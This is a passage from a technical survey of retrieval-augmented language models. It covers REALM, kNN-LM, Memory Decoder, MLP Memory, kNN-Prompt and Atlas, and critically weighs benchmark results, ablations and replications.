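
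Some names are still easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. For these cases REALM adds an empty passage, the null document, to the candidates. When retrieval is unnecessary, the null document can take the credit, so training does not have to reward an arbitrary passage. It also provides a measure of how useful a passage is, which Guu and colleagues call retrieval utility:

RU(z | x) = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | ∅, x)

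Here ∅ is the null document. If the encoder gave the correct answer a probability of 0.2 with the null document, passage B from the earlier example would have a utility of 1.39. Passage A would have a utility of −0.69, because it makes the correct answer less likely than the null document does. Utility rose steadily during pre-training and predicted later question-answering performance better than the overall log-likelihood did.

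The last problem arises when the training sentences come from the same Wikipedia text as the datastore. The passage containing the original sentence reveals the missing words, so its r(z) would be large and positive, and the retriever would learn to retrieve exact copies. Guu and colleagues exclude that passage. They also tried training on sentences from news articles while still retrieving from Wikipedia, which scored slightly higher on two of their three benchmarks.

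### The 2020 results

REALM's best-known result is an exact-match score of 40.4% on Natural Questions. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters. The two main comparisons were with T5, a Google model that here answered closed-book (without retrieval), and ORQA, Lee and colleagues' earlier retrieval system.

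| System | Retrieval | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Yes | 330 million | 40.4% | 40.7% |
| T5 | No | 11 billion | 34.5% | 37.4% |
| ORQA | Yes | 330 million | 33.3% | 36.4% |

These scores were records when Guu and colleagues published them, but other systems beat them within months. REALM was fine-tuned on about 79,000 labelled questions for Natural Questions and 3,417 for WebQuestions, another set of real search queries, so these were not few-shot results.

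The same paper reports a "zero-shot" figure of 38.5%, which measures retrieval rather than answer accuracy. It is the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the top five passages before fine-tuning.

REALM's method of training a retriever did no better than keyword search in a later comparison. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (Ram, Shachaf and colleagues, 2021) tested several retrievers on the Natural Questions test set. A retriever trained in REALM's style had the answer in its top five passages for 41.7% of questions, compared with 43.8% for the word-matching method BM25. DPR, the retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), reached 68.3% after training on labelled pairs of questions and passages. REALM's 38.5% was measured on different passages and questions, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

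### What the ORQA comparison isolates

REALM and ORQA had the same size, fine-tuning procedure and labelled questions, and both started with Inverse Cloze Task pre-training. The 7.1-point gap between them therefore comes from REALM's additional pre-training. Both systems retrieve passages, so the comparison doesn't show that retrieval is better than no retrieval.

Guu and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the pre-training and tested each version on separate validation questions.

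| Version | Exact match | Answer in top five before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Encoder reset to its state before REALM pre-training | 37.4% | 38.5% |
| Retriever reset to its state before REALM pre-training | 35.3% | 13.9% |
| Both reset (ORQA) | 31.3% | 13.9% |
| Random spans blanked out | 35.3% | 26.1% |
| Random tokens blanked out | 32.3% | 24.2% |
| Index refreshed 30 times less often | 28.7% | 15.1% |

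Compared with ORQA, the pre-trained retriever alone added 6.1 points and the pre-trained encoder alone added 4.0. Together they added 6.9, so the two gains largely overlap.

The training details mattered as much as the basic idea. Blanking out random tokens reduced REALM's lead over ORQA to one point. When the index was rarely refreshed, REALM's accuracy was 2.6 points below ORQA's, so pre-training gave worse results than skipping it.

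### What the T5 comparison leaves open

T5, unlike ORQA, has no external memory, but it differs from REALM in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of memory. It has over 30 times as many parameters, was trained on different text, and generates answers freely instead of copying a span. T5 may also have benefited from training on over 100,000 reading-comprehension examples, while REALM benefited from training that focused on names and dates.

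Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested that last difference in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They gave T5 models extra training with REALM's salient span masking, but no retrieval. Their best model, with about 11 billion parameters, reached 35.2% on Natural Questions, 5.2 points behind REALM, and 42.8% on WebQuestions, 2.1 points ahead. Part of the apparent benefit of retrieval on WebQuestions may therefore have come from the choice of which spans to mask.

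Exact match also penalises a model that phrases its own answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without more context. They expected this problem to affect retrieval systems less. The scores in the table may therefore exaggerate REALM's lead over T5.

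Better evidence for retrieval itself came a year later. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, fine-tuned a T5 model of 220 million parameters with different numbers of retrieved passages. It correctly answered 25.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions with no passages, 38.4% with one and 48.3% with 50. The retriever added another 220 million parameters and had been trained on labelled passages, so the gain may not come from the retrieved text alone. Still, the small model with retrieval clearly did better than the largest T5 without it in their comparison, which had 11 billion parameters and scored 32.8%.

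### Replications and corrections

REALM's main result held up when others repeated it. In *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021) repeated the fine-tuning from the pre-trained model and reached 39.4% on Natural Questions, against the published 40.4%. They also concluded that the original fine-tuning had been too weak. It had processed one question at a time, used approximate search and read five passages. With 16 questions at a time, exact search and ten passages, accuracy rose to 42.8%. They made these changes together, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Adding human labels for the right passages brought accuracy to 43.2%, and reading 100 passages at test time raised it to 44.8%.

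They also measured where the errors arose. On validation questions, the retrieved passages contained the answer 63% of the time, but REALM gave exactly that answer only 36% of the time. Better search alone would not have fixed this, because the encoder often failed to pick out an answer that was in the retrieved passages. Some of those passages may have contained the right words by coincidence, as in the Alabama example.

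A larger correction was to read the retrieved passages jointly instead of one at a time. In REALM's sum, each answer comes from a single passage, so the encoder cannot combine facts from two. Sachan, Patwary and colleagues compared separate and joint reading, using a T5 model for both. Separate reading scored 45.9% on Natural Questions and joint reading 49.2%. But separate reading trained the better retriever, with the answer in the top five passages for 75.0% of questions, compared with 72.1% for joint reading.

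Sachan, Reddy and colleagues combined the two in a system that reads 50 passages jointly to produce an answer, but trains the retriever on how probable the answer is given each passage separately, much as REALM does. It reached 52.5% with 440 million parameters. Training without labels for the right passages raised the share of validation questions with the answer somewhere in the top 50 from 66.4% to 86.3%. A retriever that started from DPR's labelled training reached the same share. This strongly supports REALM's central idea that a retriever can learn which passages are useful from the answers alone.

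Whether REALM's compute-heavy pre-training is worthwhile depends on how many labelled questions are available. Sachan, Patwary and colleagues found that salient span masking helped the retriever much more than the Inverse Cloze Task when they used only a small part of the Natural Questions training data. The advantage disappeared once they used more than about 40% of it. DPR's result also supports this, since a question-answering system built on DPR scored 41.5%, slightly more than REALM, without any retrieval pre-training of this kind.

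Researchers have also disagreed about whether the index needs refreshing. Lewis and colleagues kept RAG's passage embeddings fixed and found refreshing them unnecessary for strong performance. But RAG's retriever came from DPR and had already learned from labelled passages, so it needed to change less. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, saw large gains from refreshing on a small datastore of 68,000 passages. When they rebuilt the index every 100 steps, the right passage came first for 47.8% of queries, up from 39.0% with a fixed index. On Wikipedia, one rebuild took six hours with their hardware, and rebuilding only every few thousand steps gained little.

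The same researchers questioned the top-k approximation, since leaving out all other passages biases the gradient. They sampled passages using a second retriever that sees the answer during training. With Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 50.5% to 51.1% and on TriviaQA from 72.8% to 75.2%. Correcting the bias made less difference than reading passages jointly had.

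## Better next-word prediction: where the kNN-LM gain comes from

kNN-LM lowers perplexity even when its datastore contains only text that the base model has already trained on, so the gain cannot come from new information. The effect is not peculiar to the 2019 model. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large further on WikiText-103 until its perplexity reached 10.43, and a datastore then lowered it to 9.43.

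Xu and colleagues looked for the cause of the gain using a 268-million-parameter model they trained on WikiText-103. Adding a datastore of the same text lowered its perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10. They rewrote kNN-LM in a form as close as possible to an ordinary language model, then tested the remaining differences separately.

### The datastore as a giant output layer

An ordinary language model ends with an output layer, a matrix with one row, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the inner product of its final context vector with each row, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The output layer in this model had about 33,000 rows of 1,024 numbers.

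The kNN calculation has the same form. If the keys in the datastore become the rows of a matrix, that matrix has nearly 150 million rows, one for each token of the training text. Write W_sm for the ordinary output layer and W_ds for the matrix of keys. The whole of kNN-LM is then

p = (1 − λ) softmax(W_sm h_sm) + λ M softmax(top-k(W_ds ⊗ h_ds) / τ)

h_sm is the vector that enters the ordinary output layer, h_ds is the query vector, and ⊗ is the system's similarity score. The top-k step keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity, so those rows get zero probability. M is a matrix of zeros and ones that sums the probabilities of all rows holding the same token. A common word therefore has thousands of output embeddings in the datastore, one for each place it occurred, but only one in the ordinary layer.

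Using squared distance instead of an inner product makes less difference than it might seem. For a key k and a query h,

−‖k − h‖² = 2 k · h − ‖k‖² − ‖h‖²

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. If all keys had the same length, the middle term would cancel too, and squared distance would be equivalent to an inner product at half the temperature. In practice, perplexity was 19.17 with squared distance and 19.10 with the inner product.

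The remaining differences between the datastore and an ordinary output layer are the number of rows, the input vector, the approximations in the search, and the temperature.

### How much a learned layer recovers

Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a second output layer that had one row per vocabulary token. They trained only this layer and froze the rest of the model. The new layer took as input the vector that kNN-LM uses as a key, which comes from just before the final feed-forward network. The ordinary output layer takes the vector that comes out of that network.

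| Added to the base model | Perplexity alone | Perplexity when mixed with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 | – |
| Learned layer, reading the vector before the feed-forward network | 22.58 | 20.35 |
| Learned layer, reading the vector after the feed-forward network | 20.92 | 20.69 |
| Datastore, with keys from before the feed-forward network | Infinite | 19.10 |

The learned layer reached a perplexity of 20.35 without retrieval. Xu and colleagues report that this is 55% of kNN-LM's gain (53% when calculated from the perplexities in the table). They conclude that an important reason kNN-LM works is that it combines predictions from two different representations of the context.

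The third row of the table makes that explanation less convincing. The output layer in that row read the same vector as the base model's output layer, yet it recovered 40% of kNN-LM's gain and beat the base model even when used alone. Much of the benefit apparently came from training an output layer again after the rest of the model had stopped changing. Switching to the earlier vector added only 0.34 points, or 13% of kNN-LM's gain.

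Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, got a similar result with a small feed-forward network. They trained it to predict the stored token from each key, then mixed its predictions with the base model's. Perplexity fell from 20.13 to 18.68, compared with 16.92 when using a datastore. The network achieved 45% of the datastore's gain while taking up less than 4% of the space.

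The rest of the gain is harder to reproduce. When Xu and colleagues gave the learned layer up to nine rows per token, perplexity worsened slightly, from 20.35 to 20.70. But results with the datastore kept improving almost linearly as it grew from a 5% sample to the full set of entries. The researchers suspect that training pushed each token's extra rows towards the same vector, whereas stored contexts stay distinct. If so, extra rows help only when they record different uses of a word.

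### Approximate search and temperature

One would expect approximate search to cost some accuracy, but in these experiments it gave lower perplexity than exact search.

| Neighbours | Distances | Best λ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Approximate | 0.271 | 19.17 |
| Approximate | Exact | 0.176 | 19.67 |
| Exact | Exact | 0.172 | 19.74 |

Most of the difference in the table comes from the distances, but all three versions used a temperature of 1. When Xu and colleagues chose the best temperature for each version, exact distances did better than approximate ones on the full datastore. Approximate distances had therefore seemed better mostly because a temperature of 1 suited them. Approximate neighbours still did slightly better than exact ones after this tuning.

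The proposed reason is regularisation: a little imprecision stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Since the datastore holds the base model's own training text, the exact nearest neighbours may be too specific to that text. Approximate neighbours gave slightly better predictions for words that appear in many different contexts, while exact neighbours were better for predictable words such as "Francisco", which nearly always follows "San". This pattern is consistent with the regularisation explanation, but it is only a correlation.

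Temperature matters because the few tokens found among the neighbours share all the probability, which can make the kNN distribution overconfident. Choosing a better temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7% in some versions. The 2019 system of Khandelwal and colleagues had no temperature setting, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1, and that was close to the best value for it.

### Explanations that did not hold up

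Xu and colleagues tested whether kNN-LM helps simply by removing unlikely tokens. They kept only the base model's most probable tokens, between 32 and 1,024, and mixed the result back into the original distribution, but this did not help. Keeping the tokens that the search found, but ignoring their distances, lowered perplexity by at most 0.5 points.

The neighbours may also help by providing "soft labels", which spread probability over several plausible tokens, whereas ordinary training treats one token as correct and all others as wrong. If soft labels were enough, a new model trained on the base model's own output probabilities should improve the mixture too. It didn't, which suggests that the neighbours supply information that the base model's own distribution lacks.

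A more technical suspect was the softmax bottleneck. A vector of 1,024 numbers cannot produce every possible distribution over 33,000 tokens, so the output layer might be unable to express what the datastore can. Chiang and colleagues tested this directly. For each test context, they searched for an input vector z that would make the base model's existing output layer f imitate the kNN-LM distribution:

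z* = argmin KL(f(z) ‖ p_kNN-LM)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The vectors z* gave a perplexity of 16.76, slightly better than kNN-LM's 16.92. The output layer can therefore produce the better predictions, but the layers below it do not supply the vectors needed. Finding z* required the kNN-LM distribution for every test context, so the experiment does not show how to get these predictions without the datastore.

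The remaining possible explanation was ensembling, since averaging two imperfect predictors often works better than using either one alone. Xu and colleagues trained a second copy of the base model from a different random starting point and averaged the two models' predictions. Perplexity fell to 18.94, slightly lower than with the datastore. Ensembling cannot fully explain the gain, because a group of four predictors did considerably better when one of them was a datastore than when all four were ordinary models. Still, on this test, adding a 300-gigabyte datastore lowered perplexity about as much as adding a second ordinary model the same size as the first.

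### Irrelevant details and repeated passages

Chiang and colleagues propose that a datastore helps when training text contains irrelevant detail, which they call over-specification. A model trained on "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive" might fail to predict that driving was dangerous when the party is not mentioned. They tested this with sentences about 500 invented villagers. Each training sentence contained a villager's name, an irrelevant description of the villager, and the name of the villager's child. The test sentences left out the description.

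GPT-2 XL did much worse than a model that had properly learned who the children were. Adding a datastore lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69, but replacing the datastore with the small feed-forward network lowered it to 10.76, so stored examples were not the best way to supply what the base model lacked. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a conversational version of the task, and Chiang and colleagues infer that larger models alone will not solve the problem, though one model of that period is limited evidence for that conclusion. They also say that the cause of kNN-LM's gain is still not fully clear.

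Some of the gain comes simply from repeated text in Wikipedia. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) reports a test that removed from the datastore every run of eight or more tokens that also appeared in the evaluation text, along with the tokens around it. Most of the improvement on WikiText-103 came from retrieving contexts with such overlaps. This weakens the claim that lower perplexity shows better generalisation, because the model may be finding a near-copy of the sentence it has to continue. However, a datastore also helped on PG-19, a collection of books with much less repetition, so copying does not explain all of the gain.

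### Predicting rare tokens

An external memory seems well suited to rare words, since it can store words that appeared too rarely in training for the network to learn. To test this, Nishida and colleagues selected the original WikiText-103 training articles with the largest share of words and short phrases that occurred only once. They used these articles as the new validation and test text, and the remaining 117 million tokens as the datastore. The base model was GPT-2 XL.

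| Test text | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with datastore | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.37 | 10.74 | 0.291 nats |
| New split, with more rare tokens | 17.30 | 15.68 | 0.098 nats |

The datastore still helped on the new split, but only about a third as much. The neighbours had the lower average probability for tokens with fewer than about 100,000 entries. This group includes far more than rare words, since a token with 100,000 entries appears about once every 1,200 tokens.

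Several features of the datastore make rare tokens hard to find. Their keys are more scattered, relative to their average distance from the centre, than those of common tokens. For a token with fewer than ten entries, the nearest other entry usually holds a different token. In one test sentence about the operating system FreeBSD, the three nearest neighbours for "Although for legal reasons" hold "the", "Perl" and "a". Compressing the keys also introduces larger errors for rare tokens, though these errors correlated only weakly (−0.20) with how much the neighbours helped or hurt.

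Nishida and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM makes predictions of rare tokens worse. A lower average probability from kNN than from the base model does not establish that, since a large gain on one improbable token can outweigh a miss on another. For example, if the base probabilities of two tokens are 0.001 and 0.5 and the kNN probabilities are 0.4 and 0, mixing at λ = 0.25 cuts perplexity on the two tokens from 44.7 to 5.1. Mixing can also make predictions worse when the kNN average is higher. If the base probabilities are both 0.3 and the kNN probabilities are 0.65 and 0, mixing at the same λ raises the total loss from 2.41 to 2.44.

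In real predictions, too, the kNN distribution can give the correct tokens a lower average probability than the base model does and still improve the mixture's total log-probability. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the surname of the actor Derek Jacobi had a probability of 0.0012 under the base model and 0.094 under the kNN distribution. In another, the probabilities for the word "on" were 0.455 and 0.081. At λ = 0.25, the mixture would gain 3.01 nats on "Jacobi" and lose 0.23 on "on", even though the kNN distribution's average probability for the two tokens is less than half the base model's. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

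The datastore can also improve prediction when its hit rate is low. At λ = 0.25, a miss lowers the token's log-probability by 0.288 nats. If the search finds a rare token only half the time, the datastore breaks even when each successful search gives the token 2.33 times its base probability. That is a modest requirement when the base probability was close to zero, but an impossible one when it was already 0.5.

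The change in log-probability for tokens in each frequency range is needed here, but Nishida and colleagues report perplexity only for whole test sets. They also note that GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, so the results may not carry over to a model that retrieves from its own training text. Still, their evidence shows that nearest neighbours predict rare tokens unreliably, and the smaller gain on the new split makes it unlikely that rare tokens are the main source of kNN-LM's advantage.

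### Rare words in grammatical contrasts

In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (August 2026), Jing Liu and Najoung Kim found a clear benefit for sentences that contain rare words. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs covered subject–verb agreement, wh-questions (such as those with "who" or "what") and relative clauses.

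Liu and Kim sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words, counting an average above 10,000 occurrences as common and one below 1,000 as rare. They tested GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, and a small GPT-2 that they trained on 50 million words resembling what a young child hears. Both models used 16 neighbours and λ = 0.25.

| Contrast and words | GPT-2 XL | With datastore | Child-language model | With datastore |
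|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, common | 96% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Agreement, rare | 71% | 83% | 60% | 76% |
| Wh-questions, common | 93% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Wh-questions, rare | 69% | 74% | 61% | 70% |
| Relative clauses, common | 89% | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Relative clauses, rare | 41% | 70% | 48% | 65% |

Across the three contrasts, accuracy on rare-word pairs rose by 15.3 percentage points for GPT-2 XL (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 18.2) and by 14.0 points for the child-language model (11.5 to 16.6). Accuracy on common-word pairs changed by +1.7 and −1.3 points, respectively. The accuracy gap between common and rare words narrowed in every case but did not close.

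Part of the contrast arises because common-word pairs left little room for improvement. On relative clauses, the datastore removed 55% of GPT-2 XL's errors with common words and 49% with rare ones, so the proportional benefit was no greater for rare words. Limited room for improvement does not explain the contrast on agreement and wh-questions, where accuracy on common words stayed level or fell.

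These results are compatible with those of Nishida and colleagues because the two tests require different things of the datastore. Nishida and colleagues measured the probability of a rare token when it was the next word. In a grammatical pair, both sentences can contain the same rare words and differ in a common word such as "is" or "are". Retrieval then has to match the sentence structure around the rare words, but it does not have to find the rare words themselves. A small change in probability can also reverse which sentence scores higher.

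The follow-up tests support this reading. Rare-word accuracy rose more when the retrieved sequences contained the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, and even randomly chosen sequences with that structure beat closely similar ones without it. Searching by word meaning alone mostly failed to help. For rare words, retrieving 16 neighbours also worked better than retrieving 1 or 1,024 in all six comparisons. Nishida and colleagues used 1,024, which gave the best overall perplexity, but using fewer did not fix the poor results on rare tokens. Handling rare words in the context therefore seems to be a separate problem from predicting rare words, and the case for a datastore is much stronger for handling them in the context.

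### Networks that imitate the neighbours

If learned layers can recover about half of the gain, a better training target might recover the rest. Memory Decoder and MLP Memory, the networks that learn to imitate a kNN search, use such a target. For a context x whose next token is w, the loss is

L = β KL(p_kNN ‖ p_net) + (1 − β)(−ln p_net(w | x))

The left-hand term pulls the network's distribution p_net towards the neighbours' distribution, and the right-hand term is ordinary next-token training. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.5 for Memory Decoder, and Wei and colleagues set it to 0.4 for MLP Memory. Wei and colleagues got worse results with either term alone.

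The two networks take different inputs. Memory Decoder is a small transformer that takes the text itself as input, so it can work with any model that splits text into the same tokens. A Memory Decoder with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the average perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 7.58 to 3.67 on medical, financial and legal text. MLP Memory has no attention layers and takes an internal vector from the base model as input. It worked best with a vector from about 70% of the way through the model, much earlier than the vector that works best as a key in kNN-LM.

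In their developers' tests, Memory Decoder and MLP Memory both lowered perplexity more than a datastore did. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of about 15.8 alone, 12.21 with a datastore, 11.53 with Memory Decoder and 11.41 with the smallest MLP Memory, which has 221 million parameters. The size of the model that produced the training targets made little difference. Memory Decoder trained on targets from the smallest GPT-2 still lowered that model's perplexity to 14.01, compared with 15.62 with a datastore.

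The comparison may have been unfair to the datastore, however. Cao and colleagues tuned the mixing weight for their network to between 0.55 and 0.80, but fixed it at 0.25 for the datastore. GPT-2 had not trained on Wikipedia, and in such cases a larger weight on the neighbours often helps. Nishida and colleagues also used 0.25, but they tuned the temperature and the number of neighbours. Their datastore brought GPT-2 XL to 10.74, lower than Memory Decoder's 10.93 from almost the same starting point. So the networks can match a datastore, but the evidence that they beat one is weaker than it looks.

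Much of the networks' gain also comes from learning Wikipedia text. A network of the same size, trained in the ordinary way and mixed with the smallest GPT-2, achieved about 70% of Memory Decoder's reduction in log-loss. The neighbours' distributions can explain the other 30%. The original puzzle concerns a base model that has already trained on the text. The closest test of that case is Chiang and colleagues' network, which learned from the stored tokens without the neighbours' distributions and recovered less than half of the gain.

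Like a datastore, these networks leave the base model's weights unchanged. On the nine classification tasks where further training had reduced average accuracy, Memory Decoder raised it from 67.5% to 69.8%. But part of the reduction from further training came from the scoring method, which adjusts for how probable each label is in the new text. On one task, sorting questions by topic, further training cut the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 49.5% to 24.4% with the adjustment, but only from 46.6% to 42.9% without it.

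MLP Memory also improved question answering. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on five benchmarks from 32.1 to 36.1, while kNN-LM raised it to 32.6. But lower perplexity does not reliably mean better question answering. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, MLP Memory had a perplexity of 7.44 on Wikipedia text and ResMem, another add-on, had 8.66, yet ResMem answered more questions correctly.

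The networks no longer provide a list of neighbours. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes a larger successor that uses retrieval only to prepare its training targets and never receives retrieved text once trained. Someone could still search the old datastore for similar sentences, but the network would not have used them directly in its calculation. Deleting an entry from a datastore removes its influence on the next prediction. A trained network has no single entry to delete, so mistakes are also harder to correct.

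## Zero-shot and few-shot accuracy

A datastore can lower a model's perplexity without helping it classify a review or answer a question. Two studies from 2022 tested whether retrieval helps with such tasks when labelled examples are scarce. kNN-Prompt applies kNN-LM to classification with no labelled examples, and Atlas reads retrieved passages after fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled examples. Both used models that are now old, so the sizes of their gains are of only historical interest. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, still help show where the gains came from.

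### Turning word probabilities into labels

A language model can classify text without training examples if the task is rephrased as next-word prediction. To classify a film review, one can add "It was" to the end and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "great" and "terrible" as the next word. A verbalizer is the rule that matches each label to a word.

Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022), in *kNN-Prompt*, tested retrieval with GPT-2 Large on nine tasks. Four involved classifying the sentiment of reviews, two identifying the topic of a text, two judging whether one sentence implies another, and one spotting partisan news. The datastore held 465 million tokens from Wikipedia, news articles, Amazon reviews and film reviews. Adding it as in the ordinary kNN-LM, with λ = 0.3, raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%.

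The neighbours supply too few different words. Cao and colleagues later found that, with GPT-2 Large, the kNN distribution typically covers two or three tokens and puts 93% of its probability on the top one. In the nine tasks, a label word had a kNN probability above zero only about 45% of the time.

When the neighbours hold neither label word, retrieval cannot affect the answer at all. Let m₁ and m₂ be the base model's probabilities for the two label words, and k₁ and k₂ the kNN probabilities. The model picks the first label if this ratio is above 1:

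(λk₁ + (1 − λ)m₁) / (λk₂ + (1 − λ)m₂)

If k₁ and k₂ are both zero, the factor 1 − λ cancels and the ratio is m₁/m₂, the same as without a datastore. The retrieved contexts may be highly relevant, but their next words don't affect the ratio.

Shi and colleagues therefore introduced fuzzy verbalizers, which match each label to a group of words built automatically from a thesaurus-like database and word embeddings. "Good" and "perfect" then count towards "great", and "awful" and "poor" towards "terrible". Suppose the base model gives "great" a probability of 0.020 and "terrible" 0.012, while half the neighbours' weight is on "silly". The ordinary verbalizer does not count "silly", so the prediction is positive. If "silly" belongs to the negative group, it adds at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the negative label and makes the prediction negative.

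One example is a headline about delays to Sony's PSP games console. GPT-2 alone classified it as sports, probably because of the word "games". The nearest stored contexts were about video games and Sony, and their next words were "software" and "hardware". Neither word is the correct label, "technology", but a fuzzy verbalizer counts both towards it.

The remaining component, PMI calibration, corrects for words that are probable whatever the input. (PMI stands for pointwise mutual information.) It divides a word's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a neutral ending:

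score(v) = p(v | review, "It was") / p(v | "It was")

Suppose "great" has a probability of 0.010 after "It was" alone and 0.012 when a certain review comes first, while "terrible" goes from 0.002 to 0.006. "Great" is still the more probable word after the review. The correction, which needs no datastore, divides each word's probability with the review by its probability without it. This gives "great" a score of 1.2 and "terrible" a score of 3, so the prediction becomes "terrible".

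### Separating retrieval from scoring

The full method averaged 69.6%, 13.4 points more than the base model. Shi and colleagues tested every combination of the three components, so their results show what retrieval added to each way of scoring.

| Scoring method | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label words only | 56.2% | 56.6% | +0.4 |
| Fuzzy verbalizers | 63.4% | 66.5% | +3.1 |
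| PMI calibration | 65.0% | 64.2% | −0.8 |
| Both | 67.1% | 69.6% | +2.5 |

Better scoring alone accounts for 10.9 of the 13.4 points, and the datastore adds the other 2.5. The table also supports the explanation that missing label words had limited the benefit of retrieval, since retrieval helped much more once the scoring could use related words.

Much of the improvement in accuracy came from correcting the base model's general preference for one label word. On the three sets of film reviews, GPT-2 Large scored between 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Calibration corrected for this preference and raised the scores to between 74% and 77%, because the model could already tell many positive reviews from negative ones.

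The method uses no labelled examples in the prompt, but labels may have influenced its settings. Shi and colleagues chose the number of neighbours and the temperature through development experiments, and they show how accuracy on two of the review tasks varied with both. The datastore also included product and film reviews, which suited the sentiment tests. For customer reviews, 6 million tokens of Amazon reviews worked better than the whole mixed collection. Part of the 2.5 points may therefore come from access to unlabelled text that suits the task.

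With four labelled examples in the prompt, the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.5% on customer reviews, from 78.2% to 79.4% on film reviews and from 56.7% to 57.1% on partisan news. These are averages over four random sets of examples, and the choice of set often affected accuracy more than the method did. On customer reviews, the base model's standard deviation across sets was 4.1 points. Adding the examples raised the base model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.6% to 78.2% without retrieval or calibration, so they apparently corrected much of the same bias.

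Shi and colleagues also compared retrieval with further training on text from the right domain, such as Amazon reviews.

| Method | Customer reviews | Partisan news | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with calibration | 82.8% | 58.5% | 74.6% |
| Further training, with calibration | 84.1% | 61.1% | 77.8% |
| kNN-Prompt | 84.3% | 60.0% | 78.2% |

The kNN-Prompt paper concludes that a datastore adapts a model about as well as training does. The comparison is weak evidence, because kNN-Prompt used fuzzy verbalizers and the trained model apparently did not. The kNN-Prompt scores are also identical to those from the main experiment, which used the mixed datastore, so it is unclear whether they come from the specialised datastores.

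Changing the base model could affect accuracy as much as adding the datastore. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports zero-shot scores for RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with less than half the parameters of GPT-2 Large. On the seven tasks in both papers, RoBERTa averaged 71.1% without retrieval, while GPT-2 Large averaged 68.0% with calibration and 73.2% with the full kNN-Prompt method.

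### Later tests with calibrated models

Later experiments found an even smaller benefit. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) repeated the nine tasks with three newer models, using calibration, fuzzy verbalizers where feasible, and 610 million tokens from the same four sources. Average accuracy changed by +0.5 points for Llama-2 7B, 0.0 for Llama-3 8B and −0.4 for Mistral-7B (over the eight tasks with complete scores).

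Geng and colleagues interpret their results as an improvement, but the averages hardly support this. The largest gain from the datastore was 7.1 points, for Llama-3 on CommitmentBank, one of two tests of whether one sentence implies another. CommitmentBank has 56 questions, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers. On the other test, the same datastore lowered Llama-3's score by 9.4 points.

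Some gains also did not come from retrieving relevant text. A datastore of mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%, while the datastore that contained film reviews lowered it slightly. For one review that Llama-2 got right only with the textbooks, the search had found positive words in unrelated passages, and Geng and colleagues call the success coincidental.

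Two further tests fit this pattern. Cao and colleagues were already using calibrated scoring and fuzzy verbalizers when they measured the small drop with a Wikipedia datastore. Wei and colleagues found that kNN-LM improved Mistral-7B by 0.6 points, while giving the model retrieved passages as input instead improved it by 2.9 points.

Differences in test set-up can change scores by more than any of these effects. On the same eight tasks, Mistral-7B without retrieval averaged 74.5% in Geng and colleagues' tests and 69.3% in Wei and colleagues'. Both teams report the same score for it on Natural Questions, so they probably used the same model. On balance, kNN-LM does little to improve zero-shot classification when the scoring is sound.

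### How Atlas learns to use passages

Atlas produced much larger gains, on tasks that depend more on facts. Its retriever, Contriever, works much like REALM's and was pretrained without labels to match related texts. The reader is a T5 model that encodes each passage separately but can combine facts from several when it generates the answer.

Izacard and colleagues then trained the retriever and reader together on unlabelled text. They removed short runs of tokens, about 15% of each text, and trained the model to restore them using 20 retrieved passages. As in REALM, they excluded the passage that the text came from.

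They compared four ways to train the retriever and chose one called perplexity distillation. For each retrieved passage z, the reader calculates the probability of the correct output y given the input x and that passage alone. Dividing by the total over the retrieved passages gives a target share:

t(z) = p(y | z, x) / Σ p(y | z′, x)

Training moves the retriever's probabilities p(z | x) towards these targets. With a temperature of 1, it changes a passage's score in proportion to t(z) − p(z | x). REALM's rule is slow to raise the scores of useful passages that the retriever currently scores low. Here, the target t(z) does not depend on the retriever's current score, so the scores of such passages can rise much faster.

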